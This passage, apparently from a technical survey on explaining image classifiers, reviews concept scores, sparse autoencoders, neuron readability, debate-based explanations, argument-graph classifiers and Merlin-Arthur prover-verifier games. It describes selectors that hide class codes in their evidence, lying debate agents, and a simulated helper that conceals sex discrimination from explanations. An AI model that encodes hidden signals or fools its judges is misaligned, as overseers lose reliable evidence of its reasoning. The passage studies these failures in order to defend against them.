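where s_c is the judge's score for class c. If the gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) and v is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.6. The TCAV score is the share of pictures of class c with a positive sensitivity. A score of 0.9 for shirts means that in 90% of shirt pictures, moving the layer slightly towards "sleeves" would raise the shirt score. Two random sets of pictures also give a direction, so the concept's scores have to differ reliably from the scores of random directions.

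Because the score counts only signs, a sensitivity of 0.001 matters as much as one of 1.6. Interactions can also hide a concept completely. This can happen when the method is applied directly to the two inputs of the judge that accepts a class only if exactly one of two cells is lit. If half of the accepted pictures have only the left cell lit and half only the right, the sensitivity to the left cell is positive in one half and negative in the other. "Left cell lit" then gets a score of 0.5, the same as an irrelevant direction would get on average.

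The more serious limitation for a deep judge is that someone has to think of the concept first. Fox and Wiens warn about evidence that people can't interpret, and nobody will collect examples of a faint scatter of dots they have never noticed. A high score for sleeves shows that the judge responds to sleeves, but not how much of the verdict they account for, and the rest may come from patterns that have no name.

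### Concepts that nobody has to name in advance

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without being given examples. It's a second network, trained to rebuild h from a small number of directions chosen from a long list:

h ≈ b + Σ_k f_k · d_k

Here b is a constant, d_k is a direction, and f_k is zero or positive. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the f_k, so only a few directions are active for any one picture. People then look at the pictures with the largest f_k and try to say what they share.

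In principle this could find the scatter of dots, though a person would still have to recognise it in the pictures. But the reconstruction is only approximate, and the judge may use whatever the autoencoder leaves out. Sparse autoencoders also have a similar problem to the one that randomising weights exposes in saliency maps, because the usual summary scores often can't separate learned features from features that turn up in a network with random weights. Anyone who trains an autoencoder on a judge should therefore train another on the same judge with random weights, and discount any kind of feature that appears equally in both.

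A single direction may also be the wrong unit for a concept. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, based on an interview with Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes newer methods that look for small groups of directions. With these methods, the concept "rabbit" in a vision model takes up a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. This is a company's account of its own research, but it suggests why an autoencoder restricted to single directions might split one concept into several.

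### Are single neurons readable after all?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers thought they had no choice. Early work on the image classifier InceptionV1 had found a neuron that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. A neuron like this, which seems to respond to several unrelated things, is called polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. If that were generally true, a description of any one neuron in a judge would be close to meaningless.

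Nick Cammarata, who helped establish this, now disputes it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). According to Cammarata, the examples from InceptionV1 were misread, and the problem was an architecture whose later layers learned badly. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easily interpretable, compared with almost none in the original. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, not ones that mixed unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

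The essay makes a similar argument about language models. It treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models may explain much of the difference, but the new figure also depends on which activations are considered too weak to count and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

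Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, provide independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined what each neuron adds to a language model's output, as well as what makes it fire, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about a password-cracking program and the other about who wrote a Gospel. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John, so a neuron can look incoherent from its inputs while having a simple effect on the output.

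These findings are good evidence that the inside of a network is not hopelessly mixed, but much weaker evidence that anyone can explain a whole decision. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. In one model, keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts active for each token raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a LessWrong post by the user inneratom-ai (2026), allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so a reader could understand each of those neurons and still be unable to follow what they do together.

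Other researchers are more sceptical. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's thesis as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Two well-known teams have also stopped making complete explanation their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that the team is moving from trying to fully understand a model's mechanisms to work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because it needs to monitor current models and investigate their misbehaviour.

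### What would have to carry over to a judge

An Advocacy Net's judge is tiny compared with these models and has only one task, so it may be much easier to explain completely. The result for the improved InceptionV1 is the most relevant, because that network also classifies images with convolutional layers. But InceptionV1 learned from whole photographs, while a judge learns from ten dimmed copies of each picture, made by networks that adapt to whatever changes the judge's output. Neuron descriptions could explain a judge's verdicts only if three things were true, and nobody has tested them.

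Each neuron would need to respond mainly to one feature on this kind of input. A neuron might instead respond to sleeves in the shirt slot and to a dark centre in the trouser slot, and a description that left out the slots would then be wrong.

The descriptions would also have to predict when a neuron fires on evidence nobody used to write them, including evidence from advocates that argue for the wrong class. This is probably the hardest requirement. A neuron that fires on pictures of ships looks like a ship detector even if it responds to the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, because real ships contain those patterns too. The label "ship" would then be correct for ordinary pictures but wouldn't identify what makes the neuron fire. One way to check a description is to show it to people with the ten pieces of evidence and ask them whether the neuron fired.

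Finally, each verdict would have to depend on few enough neurons for a person to follow. This is easy to measure with the sparsity test from language models, which keeps the strongest k neurons in a layer, sets the others to zero, and finds the smallest k that leaves the judge's probabilities nearly unchanged. A short written explanation may be possible if k is 12. At 600, readable neurons won't be enough, and it would make more sense to train the judge on concepts from the start, as the Neural Concept Verifier does.

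### A debate about the judge's internal features

An explanation can present the features that affected a verdict as a dispute between the two most likely classes, instead of just listing them. *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* (Kori, Glocker and Toni, 2022) presents the earlier version of this idea, and FAX ("free argumentative exchanges"), a 2025 system by Kori and colleagues, develops it further. Both explain an already trained classifier, so they could be applied to a judge without changing it.

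The debaters need a fixed set of features to refer to. A classifier's internal features are lists of continuous values, and no two pictures produce exactly the same ones. Both systems therefore learn a codebook, a limited set of standard lists, and replace each feature with the nearest entry. If the codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), the feature (0.9, 0.2) becomes (1, 0). Visual Debates has one codebook, while FAX has one for each class and uses the one for the class the classifier predicted. The original classifier was not trained on these rounded features, so each system also trains a surrogate, a new classifier that takes codebook entries as input and learns to reproduce the original's predictions.

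Two agents then take turns to select one entry each. In FAX, the proponent argues for the predicted class and the opponent for the runner-up. Each agent is a recurrent network that updates an internal memory after every turn, and its private classifier turns this memory into a degree of confidence in the prediction. In the example that introduces Visual Debates, the proponent selects a cat's pointy ears and eyes, and the opponent selects its fur and the area around its nose, which could also belong to a dog. The system displays a coarse heat map for each entry, enlarged and laid over the picture, and people add the descriptions in words.

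The reward determines what the agents learn to select. In Visual Debates, each round compares the surrogate's confidence in the predicted class y when it receives all the features, z, with its confidence when it receives only the two that the agents just selected:

Δ = |q(z)_y − q(the two selected features)_y|

If Δ is at most a threshold τ, the proponent gets +1 and the opponent −1. Otherwise, the proponent gets −1 and the opponent +1. Suppose the surrogate's confidence in "cat" is 0.95 with all features and 0.90 with only the ears and the fur. With τ = 0.1, the proponent wins the round. If the confidence with only the ears and the fur had been 0.60, the opponent would have won. At the end, an agent gets one more point if its final claim matches the surrogate's verdict on all the selected features and the other agent's claim doesn't.

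Under this rule, the opponent wins a round when the pair fails to reproduce the surrogate's confidence, so it can win by choosing either a feature that suggests a dog or one that carries no information. An entry the opponent selected therefore isn't necessarily evidence for the other class, although the reward for the final claim may discourage it from choosing uninformative features.

FAX replaces this rule with each agent's own confidence. At each turn, the proponent's reward is its private classifier's confidence in the prediction, given everything selected so far, and the opponent's reward is minus its own confidence. Each agent also uses its private classifier to interpret the other agent's selections. If a new feature lowers the agent's confidence, the agent records it as an attack on the prediction. Otherwise, the agent records it as a support. Suppose the opponent selects the fur.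 If the proponent's confidence falls from 0.70 to 0.62, the fur is an attack with a strength of 0.08. If it rises to 0.74, the fur is a support with a strength of 0.04, even though the opponent selected it as an attack. The exchanges are "free" in the sense that each agent's own classifier determines whether a feature is an attack or a support. The paper's everyday example is a disagreement over whether pineapple on the pizza is a reason to avoid a restaurant.

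Kori and colleagues prove that an attack never raises an agent's confidence and a support never lowers it. This is true by construction, because the system assigns the attack and support labels according to which way the confidence moved. The strengths depend on the order of selection. With the judge of the handwritten 9, the left stroke would have a strength of 0 if selected first and 0.30 if selected after the top stroke, but a person reading the debate sees only one of these numbers.

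### What the surrogate costs

FAX measures faithfulness by correctness and completeness. Correctness is the share of test pictures for which the surrogate outputs the true class. Completeness is the share for which the surrogate, given the agents' memories of the debate, outputs the class the original classifier predicted. FAX also measures consensus, the share of debates in which the agents end in agreement, and the persuasion rate, the share in which the other agent ends with the proponent's initial view.

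The experiments used two sets of face images, AFHQ for animals and FFHQ for people. The table gives the results for DenseNet-121, a standard image network, when it was trained normally, trained with 10% of the labels switched at random, or left with random weights. The third numerical column is calculated from the first two. If a classifier is right on 96% of the pictures and its surrogate on 78%, they must disagree on at least 18%.

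| Classifier | Its accuracy | Surrogate's correctness | Least possible disagreement | Completeness | Consensus | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, normal | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Animals, switched labels | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Animals, random weights | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| People, normal | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
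| People, switched labels | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| People, random weights | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

FAX scores 0.99 for completeness on the normally trained animal classifier, against 0.70 for Grad-CAM and 0.54 for LIME. But the comparison favours FAX, because neither of the other methods comes with a network trained to reproduce the classifier's answers, and the paper doesn't explain how it turned their heat maps into predictions.

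The correctness figures are more worrying. The surrogate and the classifier disagree on nearly a fifth of the animal pictures, if not more. With switched labels, the surrogate for human faces is right far more often than the original classifier. That is a fault in a surrogate, which is meant to copy the classifier's answers, unless the paper scored the two against different labels. A user can check whether the two agree on a given picture and discard the debate if they don't, but agreement doesn't show that they reached the answer for the same reasons.

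The surrogate differs from the classifier on 18% of the animals but matches it on 99% after a debate, and the reason may be that the features encode the classifier's prediction. That prediction determines which agent is the proponent and which class's codebook supplies the features, so a feature's origin can reveal the predicted class regardless of what the feature looks like in the picture. The paper doesn't test for this. A simple check would be to run the same picture through a different class's codebook and see whether the surrogate's answer follows the picture or the codebook.

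The rewards don't ensure faithfulness either, because they depend on the agents' private classifiers. Training ties these classifiers to the classes the agents represent, but no term checks whether a feature that raises the proponent's confidence would also raise the original classifier's. Testing this requires removing the feature from the original classifier's internal layer and running the rest of the network, a deletion test on features instead of pixels.

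Consensus is hard to interpret as a sign of quality. Kori and colleagues reward the agents for disagreeing, so they take high consensus to mean that features of one class have leaked into another's codebook. Consensus does rise when labels are switched. They also conclude that persuasion is rarer for random classifiers, but the animal classifier with random weights has the highest persuasion rate in the table.

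Longer debates are more faithful to the network but harder to read. In Visual Debates, debates about a ResNet trained on MNIST matched the network's prediction 45% of the time at length 4 and 85% at length 10. On animal faces, the match rose from 81% to 97%. Kori and colleagues concede that for complex pictures the codebook entries may have no meaning people can understand. They hypothesise that the agents make true and honest arguments at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The game's rules guarantee that such an equilibrium exists, but not that training reaches it or that the arguments there are honest. Neither paper tested the debates on people, so the debate format may make a verdict look better explained than it is.

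### A judge made of training examples

A surrogate is unnecessary if the arguments produce the verdict. In *Deep Arguing*, Gould and Toni (2026) build a classifier from a graph in which labelled training pictures support pictures with the same label and attack pictures with a different one. A clustering method selects five representative training pictures for each class. Each class also has a target argument, representing the claim that a new picture belongs to that class. The new picture joins the graph by attacking the training pictures that are irrelevant to it, and the classifier predicts the class whose target argument ends up strongest.

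Every argument i starts with a base score τ_i between 0 and 1. The strengths then change in rounds:

strength_i(t + 1) = max(0, τ_i + Σ_j w_ji · strength_j(t))

The weight w_ji is negative if j attacks i and positive if j supports it. An invented graph with one training picture of a ship, one of a truck and a target for each class is small enough to compute by hand. The new picture attacks the ship picture with a weight of −0.1 and the truck picture with −0.9. Each training picture supports its own class's target with 0.3 and attacks the other target with −0.4.

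| Argument | Base score | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New picture | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training picture of a ship | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Training picture of a truck | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Target "ship" | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Target "truck" | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

In the second round, the ship target's strength is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.90 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.73. Further rounds change nothing, and the verdict is "ship" because, as the graph shows, the new picture nearly eliminated the truck and left little to attack the ship target. If the new picture had attacked the truck with only −0.1, both targets would have finished at 0.41.

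Neural networks set the base scores and weights. For the weights, a network turns each picture into d features, and a formula compares two pictures feature by feature to measure how much more "exceptional" one is than the other:

exceptionality(i, j) = max(0, average over l of [2 · sigmoid(α · (f_l(i) − f_l(j))) − 1])

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, where α is 1,000 and d is 64, each term is close to +1 if picture i has the larger value and −1 if picture j does. The result is roughly the share of features on which i has the larger value minus the share on which j does, or zero if that is negative. The new picture attacks a training picture with a strength of 1 minus its exceptionality relative to that picture. The −0.9 for the truck thus means that the new picture had the larger value on about 35 of 64 features, and the −0.1 for the ship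 means that it did on about 61.

Training also simplifies the graph by weakening the direct connection between two pictures when a third lies between them. If picture i is more exceptional than j by 0.8, but a third picture k lies between them, with i ahead of k by 0.7 and k ahead of j by 0.6, the weight from i to j drops to about 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. For attacks, this applies only when k has the same label as i. Other terms in the loss discourage weak connections. They also discourage cycles, because arguments that attack each other in a circle may never settle. Cycles can still occur, so the system stops after a fixed number of rounds, ten for CIFAR-10.

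### How well it classifies

Gould and Toni compare Deep Arguing with ordinary networks that use the same feature extractor followed by a linear layer. They report macro F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores, as a percentage over five runs.

| Data | Deep Arguing | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.95 ± 0.21 | 82.69 ± 0.41 |
| MNIST | 96.30 ± 1.22 | 93.52 ± 4.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.83 ± 1.04 | 81.41 ± 5.35 |
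| Adult (census records) | 78.78 ± 0.75 | 79.01 ± 0.45 |
| Chess endgames | 75.93 ± 2.06 | 82.42 ± 1.33 |

Deep Arguing is ahead on all three image sets and well behind on chess, but the image baselines are weak. Fox and Wiens's simplest network had an accuracy about 6 points above the ordinary network's macro F1 on MNIST and 8 points above it on Fashion-MNIST. The two measures should be similar on these sets because their classes are about equally common. The large standard deviations also suggest that some of the ordinary networks trained badly, perhaps because they used settings chosen for Deep Arguing. The results show that a graph of examples can classify about as well as a linear layer on top of the same small network, but not how it would compare with a good modern classifier.

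### Is the graph faithful?

The paper's case study explains why the system classified one CIFAR-10 picture as a ship rather than a truck. The new picture attacks all but one of the trucks as irrelevant, but it attacks only one ship, the one photographed from above. No truck attacks a ship. Most of the trucks are therefore weakened and most of the ships are intact, so the ship target ends up stronger. A reader can look at the training pictures themselves, which is an advantage over a scatter of pixels.

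Gould and Toni describe such explanations as faithful, but report no test of faithfulness and no study with users. The description is justified in one respect, because computing the strengths in the full graph is what produces the verdict. Anyone can therefore delete an argument, run the rounds again and see exactly what it contributed. This isn't possible with FAX, because its debates take place outside the classifier.

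However, the reader sees only a small part of that computation. With five training pictures and a target for each of ten classes, the full graph has 60 arguments besides the new picture and as many as 1,830 connections. The case study shows only two classes and leaves out every connection weaker than 0.25. It would therefore omit a frog that attacks the trucks, or fifty weak attacks that together outweigh a strong one. One can check the displayed part by running the rounds on it alone. If the ship target no longer wins, or wins by a very different margin, the displayed part isn't a faithful explanation of the verdict.

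Even the full graph doesn't explain why the new picture counts as irrelevant to a particular truck. The weight comes from comparing 64 unnamed features, and "exceptional" means roughly that a picture is far from the average of the data as the network represents it. On CIFAR-10, the features come from a ResNet that had already learned to classify these pictures before the graph was built, so the ResNet may have done most of the classification. It may also rely on patterns that people can't see. A person might notice that the rejected ship was photographed from above, and the camera angle is a plausible reason for the rejection, but the case study doesn't test it.

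Deep Arguing therefore has much the same limitation as a linear judge, whose score anyone can break down exactly into terms that may be unreadable. But it has fewer and better terms to investigate. Each weight is a single number that depends on two pictures, so the methods for attributing a verdict can also attribute a weight. We could cover the new picture's hull, background and sky in turn to see which changes the −0.9 for the truck, or compare the rejected ship with other photographs taken from above. An explanation would then consist of the training pictures that decided the verdict and the parts of the new picture that made them relevant, and we could put both through the same faithfulness tests.

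## Training with an opponent so that evidence must be informative

When a selector and a judge train towards the same goal, they can settle on a code. L2X, for example, encoded the digit in its choice of which single pixel to keep. An opponent makes such codes unreliable because it can send the signal for "shirt" from a picture of trousers. The judge then has to rely on evidence that is hard to find in pictures of other classes.

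The competing advocates in an Advocacy Net already oppose one another in this way, but their judge must always name a class and receives all ten pieces of evidence at once. Changing both makes it possible to prove something about how informative the evidence is.

### A debate over a few pixels

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Their first test used MNIST digits, with a network as the judge.

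The two agents see a digit that the judge doesn't. One claims the true class and the other a false one. They take turns revealing one lit pixel each, until the judge has four or six. An agent wins if the judge scores its class higher than its opponent's, whatever the scores of the other eight classes. An agent can't lie about a pixel, but it can choose pixels that mislead.

The judge had learned beforehand to classify digits from randomly chosen lit pixels. It stayed frozen during the games because debate aims to settle questions whose answers nobody knows, and training the judge during the games would require those answers. The agents didn't learn either. They chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations. For each picture, the honest agent had to win nine separate games, one against each possible lie.

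| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels (%) | Honest agent wins if the lie can change (%) | Honest agent wins if the lie is fixed in advance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

Fixing the lie in advance matters a great deal, because otherwise the liar wins whenever the judge prefers any wrong class, and it can switch to whichever one suits the pixels revealed so far.

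Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 passed easily for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. The agents could reveal only lit pixels, so the honest agent could not show a black gap where an 8 would have a stroke. Argument maps have the same difficulty with missing strokes.

The result shows that an opponent can make selected pixels more reliable than random ones, at least for this judge, but not that a person could recognise a digit from six pixels. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and found in informal play that lying was extremely difficult. But those debaters could talk and draw rectangles, and each could reveal only one pixel, so most of the evidence was verbal.

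### An opponent for each class

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses opponents to train a system that selects words from reviews. Like an Advocacy Net, the system looks for evidence for every class, including the wrong ones. Each class has three players. For the class "positive", an honest selector picks words from positive reviews, and an opponent picks words from negative reviews. A discriminator receives one selection at a time and estimates the probability that it came from the honest selector. Training rewards both selectors for raising that probability, and rewards the discriminator for telling their selections apart.

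Suppose the honest selector tries to use a comma as its signal for "positive". Commas are just as common in negative reviews, so the opponent can select them too, and the discriminator learns nothing from a comma. The paper proves a general version of this under the simplifying assumption that words occur, and are selected, independently of one another. If the honest selector picks word i in a share p_i of positive reviews, and the word occurs in a share q_i of negative ones, the opponent's best response is to pick it in a share

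min(p_i, q_i)

of negative reviews. If "excellent" occurs in 40% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, the honest selector can pick it in 40% of its reviews and the opponent in only 5%. With equally common classes, a selection containing the word then has an 89% chance of being honest (0.40/0.45). The honest selector therefore does best with words that are much more common in its own class.

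Of the words the method selected as evidence for the true class in Amazon book reviews, people had also marked 68.7%, compared with 55.1% for a selector and predictor trained without an opponent. For electronics the figures were 70.0% and 49.7%. The method did worse on comments about the aroma of beers, with an F1 score of 40.1 against 57.3, possibly because those comments often mix praise and complaint.

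Chang and colleagues also showed people only the selected words and asked them to guess the sentiment. When the words had been selected to support the wrong class, a wrong guess counted as a success. For one beer, the evidence for a good appearance was "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention", and the evidence against it was "really light body like water". Their method did best in all but two of the comparisons. People could evidently read this evidence, since they had to understand it to be misled. But the test measured whether they guessed the class the words were selected to support, not whether they could predict the discriminator's output.

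### A judge that can answer "don't know"

Sea and sky may be equally common in pictures of boats and pictures of islands. A helper that sees the whole picture can still send the judge a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. The judge learns the code and is always right, although neither patch is evidence of either class.

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain what a deceiver changes. The deceiver takes a picture of a boat and sends a patch of sky, so the judge answers "island". Because the judge can't tell who sent a patch, its best response is to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. The old code now fails, so the helper has to send something that only boats have, such as part of a hull.

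Without the "don't know" option, the judge would have to assign sea to one of the classes, and the deceiver could then mislead the judge by showing it the sea in any picture of the other class that had some. The names Merlin (the helper), Morgana (the deceiver) and Arthur (the judge) follow the Merlin-Arthur protocols of complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover sends evidence to a verifier with limited computing power.

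In the image experiments, the helper and the deceiver each select at most k pixels. Two losses measure how well the judge handles them:

L_help = −log P(true class | helper's pixels)

L_deceive = −log [P(true class | deceiver's pixels) + P("don't know" | deceiver's pixels)]

The helper minimises L_help and the deceiver maximises L_deceive. The judge minimises (1 − γ) · L_help + γ · L_deceive, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the judge responds to the deceiver's pixels with 0.1 for the true class, 0.6 for "don't know" and 0.3 for a wrong class, L_deceive is −log(0.1 + 0.6), or about 0.36. Moving the 0.3 to "don't know" would bring L_deceive to zero. The MNIST experiments set γ above 0.5, so resisting the deceiver counts for more than agreeing with the helper.

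### What the error rates guarantee

The three-player game has two error rates, both measurable on test pictures. The completeness error, ε_c, is the share of pictures for which the judge fails to name the right class from the helper's selection. The soundness error, ε_s, is the share for which the deceiver gets the judge to name the wrong class. A "don't know" answer counts towards the completeness error but not the soundness error. Each rate is reported for whichever of the two classes has the higher error.

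A reader of the evidence needs a different quantity, the precision of the selected features. We can take one picture, let the helper select a feature from it, and collect every picture that contains the same feature. The precision is the share of those pictures that belong to the same class as the first one. A patch of sea has a precision of 0.5, and a feature that occurs only in boats has a precision of 1. On realistic photographs, nobody can measure this directly, because a feature large enough to identify the class will probably occur in only one picture in the dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore derive a lower bound on the average precision from the two error rates:

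precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) · ε_s / [1 − ε_c + (κ/α) · ε_s / B]

B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller one.

The relative success rate, α, corrects for a weak deceiver. Some pictures of islands may contain a feature that the helper uses successfully for boats. For the class "boat", the rate compares how often the deceiver convinces the judge of "boat" in those pictures with how often the helper does in pictures of boats that contain such a feature. α is the lower of this value and the corresponding one for islands. If the deceiver succeeds only half as often as the helper, α is 0.5, and the formula doubles the soundness error. The deceiver has to find the features that the helper can find, but it doesn't have to be perfect.

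The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures whether features spread over many pictures in one class are packed into a few in the other. A value of 1 means there is no such asymmetry.

With a completeness error of 0.05, a soundness error of 0.02 and the other three quantities at 1, the bound is

1 − 0.05 − 0.02/(0.95 + 0.02) ≈ 0.93

The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as κ and α become less favourable. The last column uses a second inequality from the paper to convert precision into the minimum information that the selected feature provides about the class on average. With two equally common classes, knowing the class provides 1 bit.

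| κ | α | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 39 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

The error rates are estimated from a limited number of test pictures, so the paper's formula adds a margin to both. With 1,000 pictures in each class, the margin is about 0.047 for 95% confidence, which lowers the first guarantee from 0.93 to 0.83.

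### How useless features can pass

A set of 14 pictures shows why the bound needs κ. One class contains six pictures with a single fish, each a different fish, and one picture with six different fruits. The other class contains six pictures with a single fruit and one picture with all six fish. The helper sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and the judge learns to accept them as evidence for those classes.

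Every fish occurs once in each class, so its precision is 0.5, the same as for sea and sky. But the strategy fails on only two of the 14 pictures, the crowded ones, and the deceiver can exploit it only on those two, so both error rates are 1/7. Here κ is 6, and the bound guarantees a precision of only 0.36, which is correct but useless. With 100 fish and 100 fruits instead of six of each, both error rates would drop to about 1%, but the features would still be uninformative.

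The paper proves that κ can't exceed the number of features that one picture can contain, but this limit is too high to help much. A 28 by 28 picture contains 625 four-by-four patches, and in the example with error rates of 0.05 and 0.02, the guarantee is already worthless at a κ of 39. If any set of pixels counts as a feature, the limit grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues can't compute κ for realistic data, but they conjecture that a helper would have trouble finding a feature set with a high κ even where one exists. That seems plausible, since the code would also have to work on new pictures, but the guarantee depends on it and nobody has checked it.

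α can fail as well. Suppose the pictures in one class have a few lit pixels whose brightness adds up to a fixed total, and each has a counterpart in the other class with the same lit pixels plus many more. The helper sends all the lit pixels of a picture in the first class, and the judge checks the total. To fool the judge with a counterpart, the deceiver has to find a few pixels among many that add up to the same total, and no efficient general method for this is known. The soundness error may therefore be close to zero even though the selected pixels occur in both classes. For small tables of data, an exhaustive search removes this worry. A record with 14 entries has only 3,432 different selections of seven.

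### Why the judge should see one selection at a time

In a debate, the judge receives evidence from both sides before it decides. Wäldchen and colleagues show with another example that the opponent may then fail to make the evidence informative. Each "picture" is a pair of neighbouring numbers, such as (3, 4), and neighbouring pairs belong to opposite classes. The number 3 also occurs in (2, 3), and the number 4 in (4, 5), so a single number does not indicate the class.

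The helper always reveals the smaller number. Among the pairs that fit the revealed numbers, the judge picks the one with the highest total. For (3, 4), the helper reveals 3. If the opponent also reveals 3, the judge chooses (3, 4) over (2, 3), and if the opponent reveals 4, only (3, 4) fits. The judge is always right, whatever the opponent does, although the helper's feature is useless by itself.

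An Advocacy Net has the same loophole, because its judge combines ten pieces of evidence. Competition between advocates therefore can't guarantee that the trouser evidence is informative on its own. The obvious change is to have the judge score each piece separately, allow it to answer "don't know", and penalise it for accepting a wrong advocate's case. Nobody has reported trying this on an Advocacy Net. It would probably reduce accuracy, since some classes are easier to recognise by comparing the cases.

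### Trying to hide discrimination

A company might want a classifier that discriminates and an explanation that hides the discrimination. Wäldchen and colleagues simulated this with census records. They trained the judge to accept men and reject women, and let the helper reveal one entry from each record. They then added a penalty for revealing the person's sex.

| Does the judge train against the deceiver? | Penalty for revealing sex | What the helper reveals | Does the discrimination work? |
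|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | Sex | Yes |
| No | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | Yes |
| Yes | 3.5 | Sex | Yes |
| Yes | 10 | Other entries | No, only 45% correct |

The second row is a code like the sea-and-sky one. Every record contains both education and working hours, so the deceiver can reveal the wrong one. Once the judge has to resist this, the helper either reveals the true reason or can't discriminate reliably.

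For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary networks on the same task, each with a penalty on the score that one attribution method gave to sex. They did this for six post-hoc methods, including integrated gradients. Every network stayed above 98% accuracy, and none of the explanations strongly highlighted sex any more. This is good evidence that the game resists a manipulation that defeats common attribution methods, though the task was very simple.

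The researchers had removed two entries, marital status and relationship, that are closely related to sex. When they restored these entries, the helper reached 71% under the highest penalty, mostly by revealing the relationship entry. This is consistent with the theory, because whether someone is a husband or a wife is informative about their sex. But a person would have to recognise that the entry was standing in for sex.

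Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use its own deceiver to test a company's judge. This deceiver would have to search as well as the company's helper does, or the judge would look sounder than it is.

### The bound on handwritten digits

MNIST is simple enough that the researchers could estimate the real precision and compare the bound with it. They used two pairs of digits (2 and 4, 6 and 9) and counted how many pictures shared each selected feature. One feature from a 4 appeared in 13 pictures, all 4s, and one from a 2 appeared in 16, all 2s.

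The bound was always below the estimated precision. It was close for larger selections but fell sharply for very small ones, partly because the judge tended to stop identifying one class when it received few pixels. The bound was also too low when the helper was a trained network and the deceiver searched each test picture directly, since this gave the deceiver an advantage.

This supports the assumption that κ and α are harmless on these digits. The support is limited because a feature found in only one picture automatically has an estimated precision of 1, and a feature appears in fewer pictures as it grows. The theorem also covers only two classes and requires each picture to have exactly one correct class.

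The more important limitation for someone reading the evidence is that the bound doesn't involve people. An opponent can stop the helper from using uninformative evidence without making the helper's evidence readable. For example, five faint specks that occur only in pictures of shirts have a precision of 1. A deceiver can't find them in pictures of trousers, so the game doesn't train the helper to choose a sleeve instead. The same is true of a watermark that happens to appear on every shirt in the dataset.

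### Playing the game with concepts

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) addresses readability by having the players select from a list of concepts that describe the picture. A separate network produces this list and stays frozen during the game. For photographs, the network is based on CLIP and scores how well each concept fits the picture. The helper and the deceiver each pick 32 concepts for photographs and 12 for CLEVR-Hans, which consists of artificial scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The judge is a nonlinear network that receives only the selected concepts and can refuse to decide.

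In the table, completeness is the share of pictures classified correctly from the helper's selection, and soundness is the share for which the deceiver fails to cause a wrong answer. COCOLogic is a set of photographs classified by logical rules about the objects in them.

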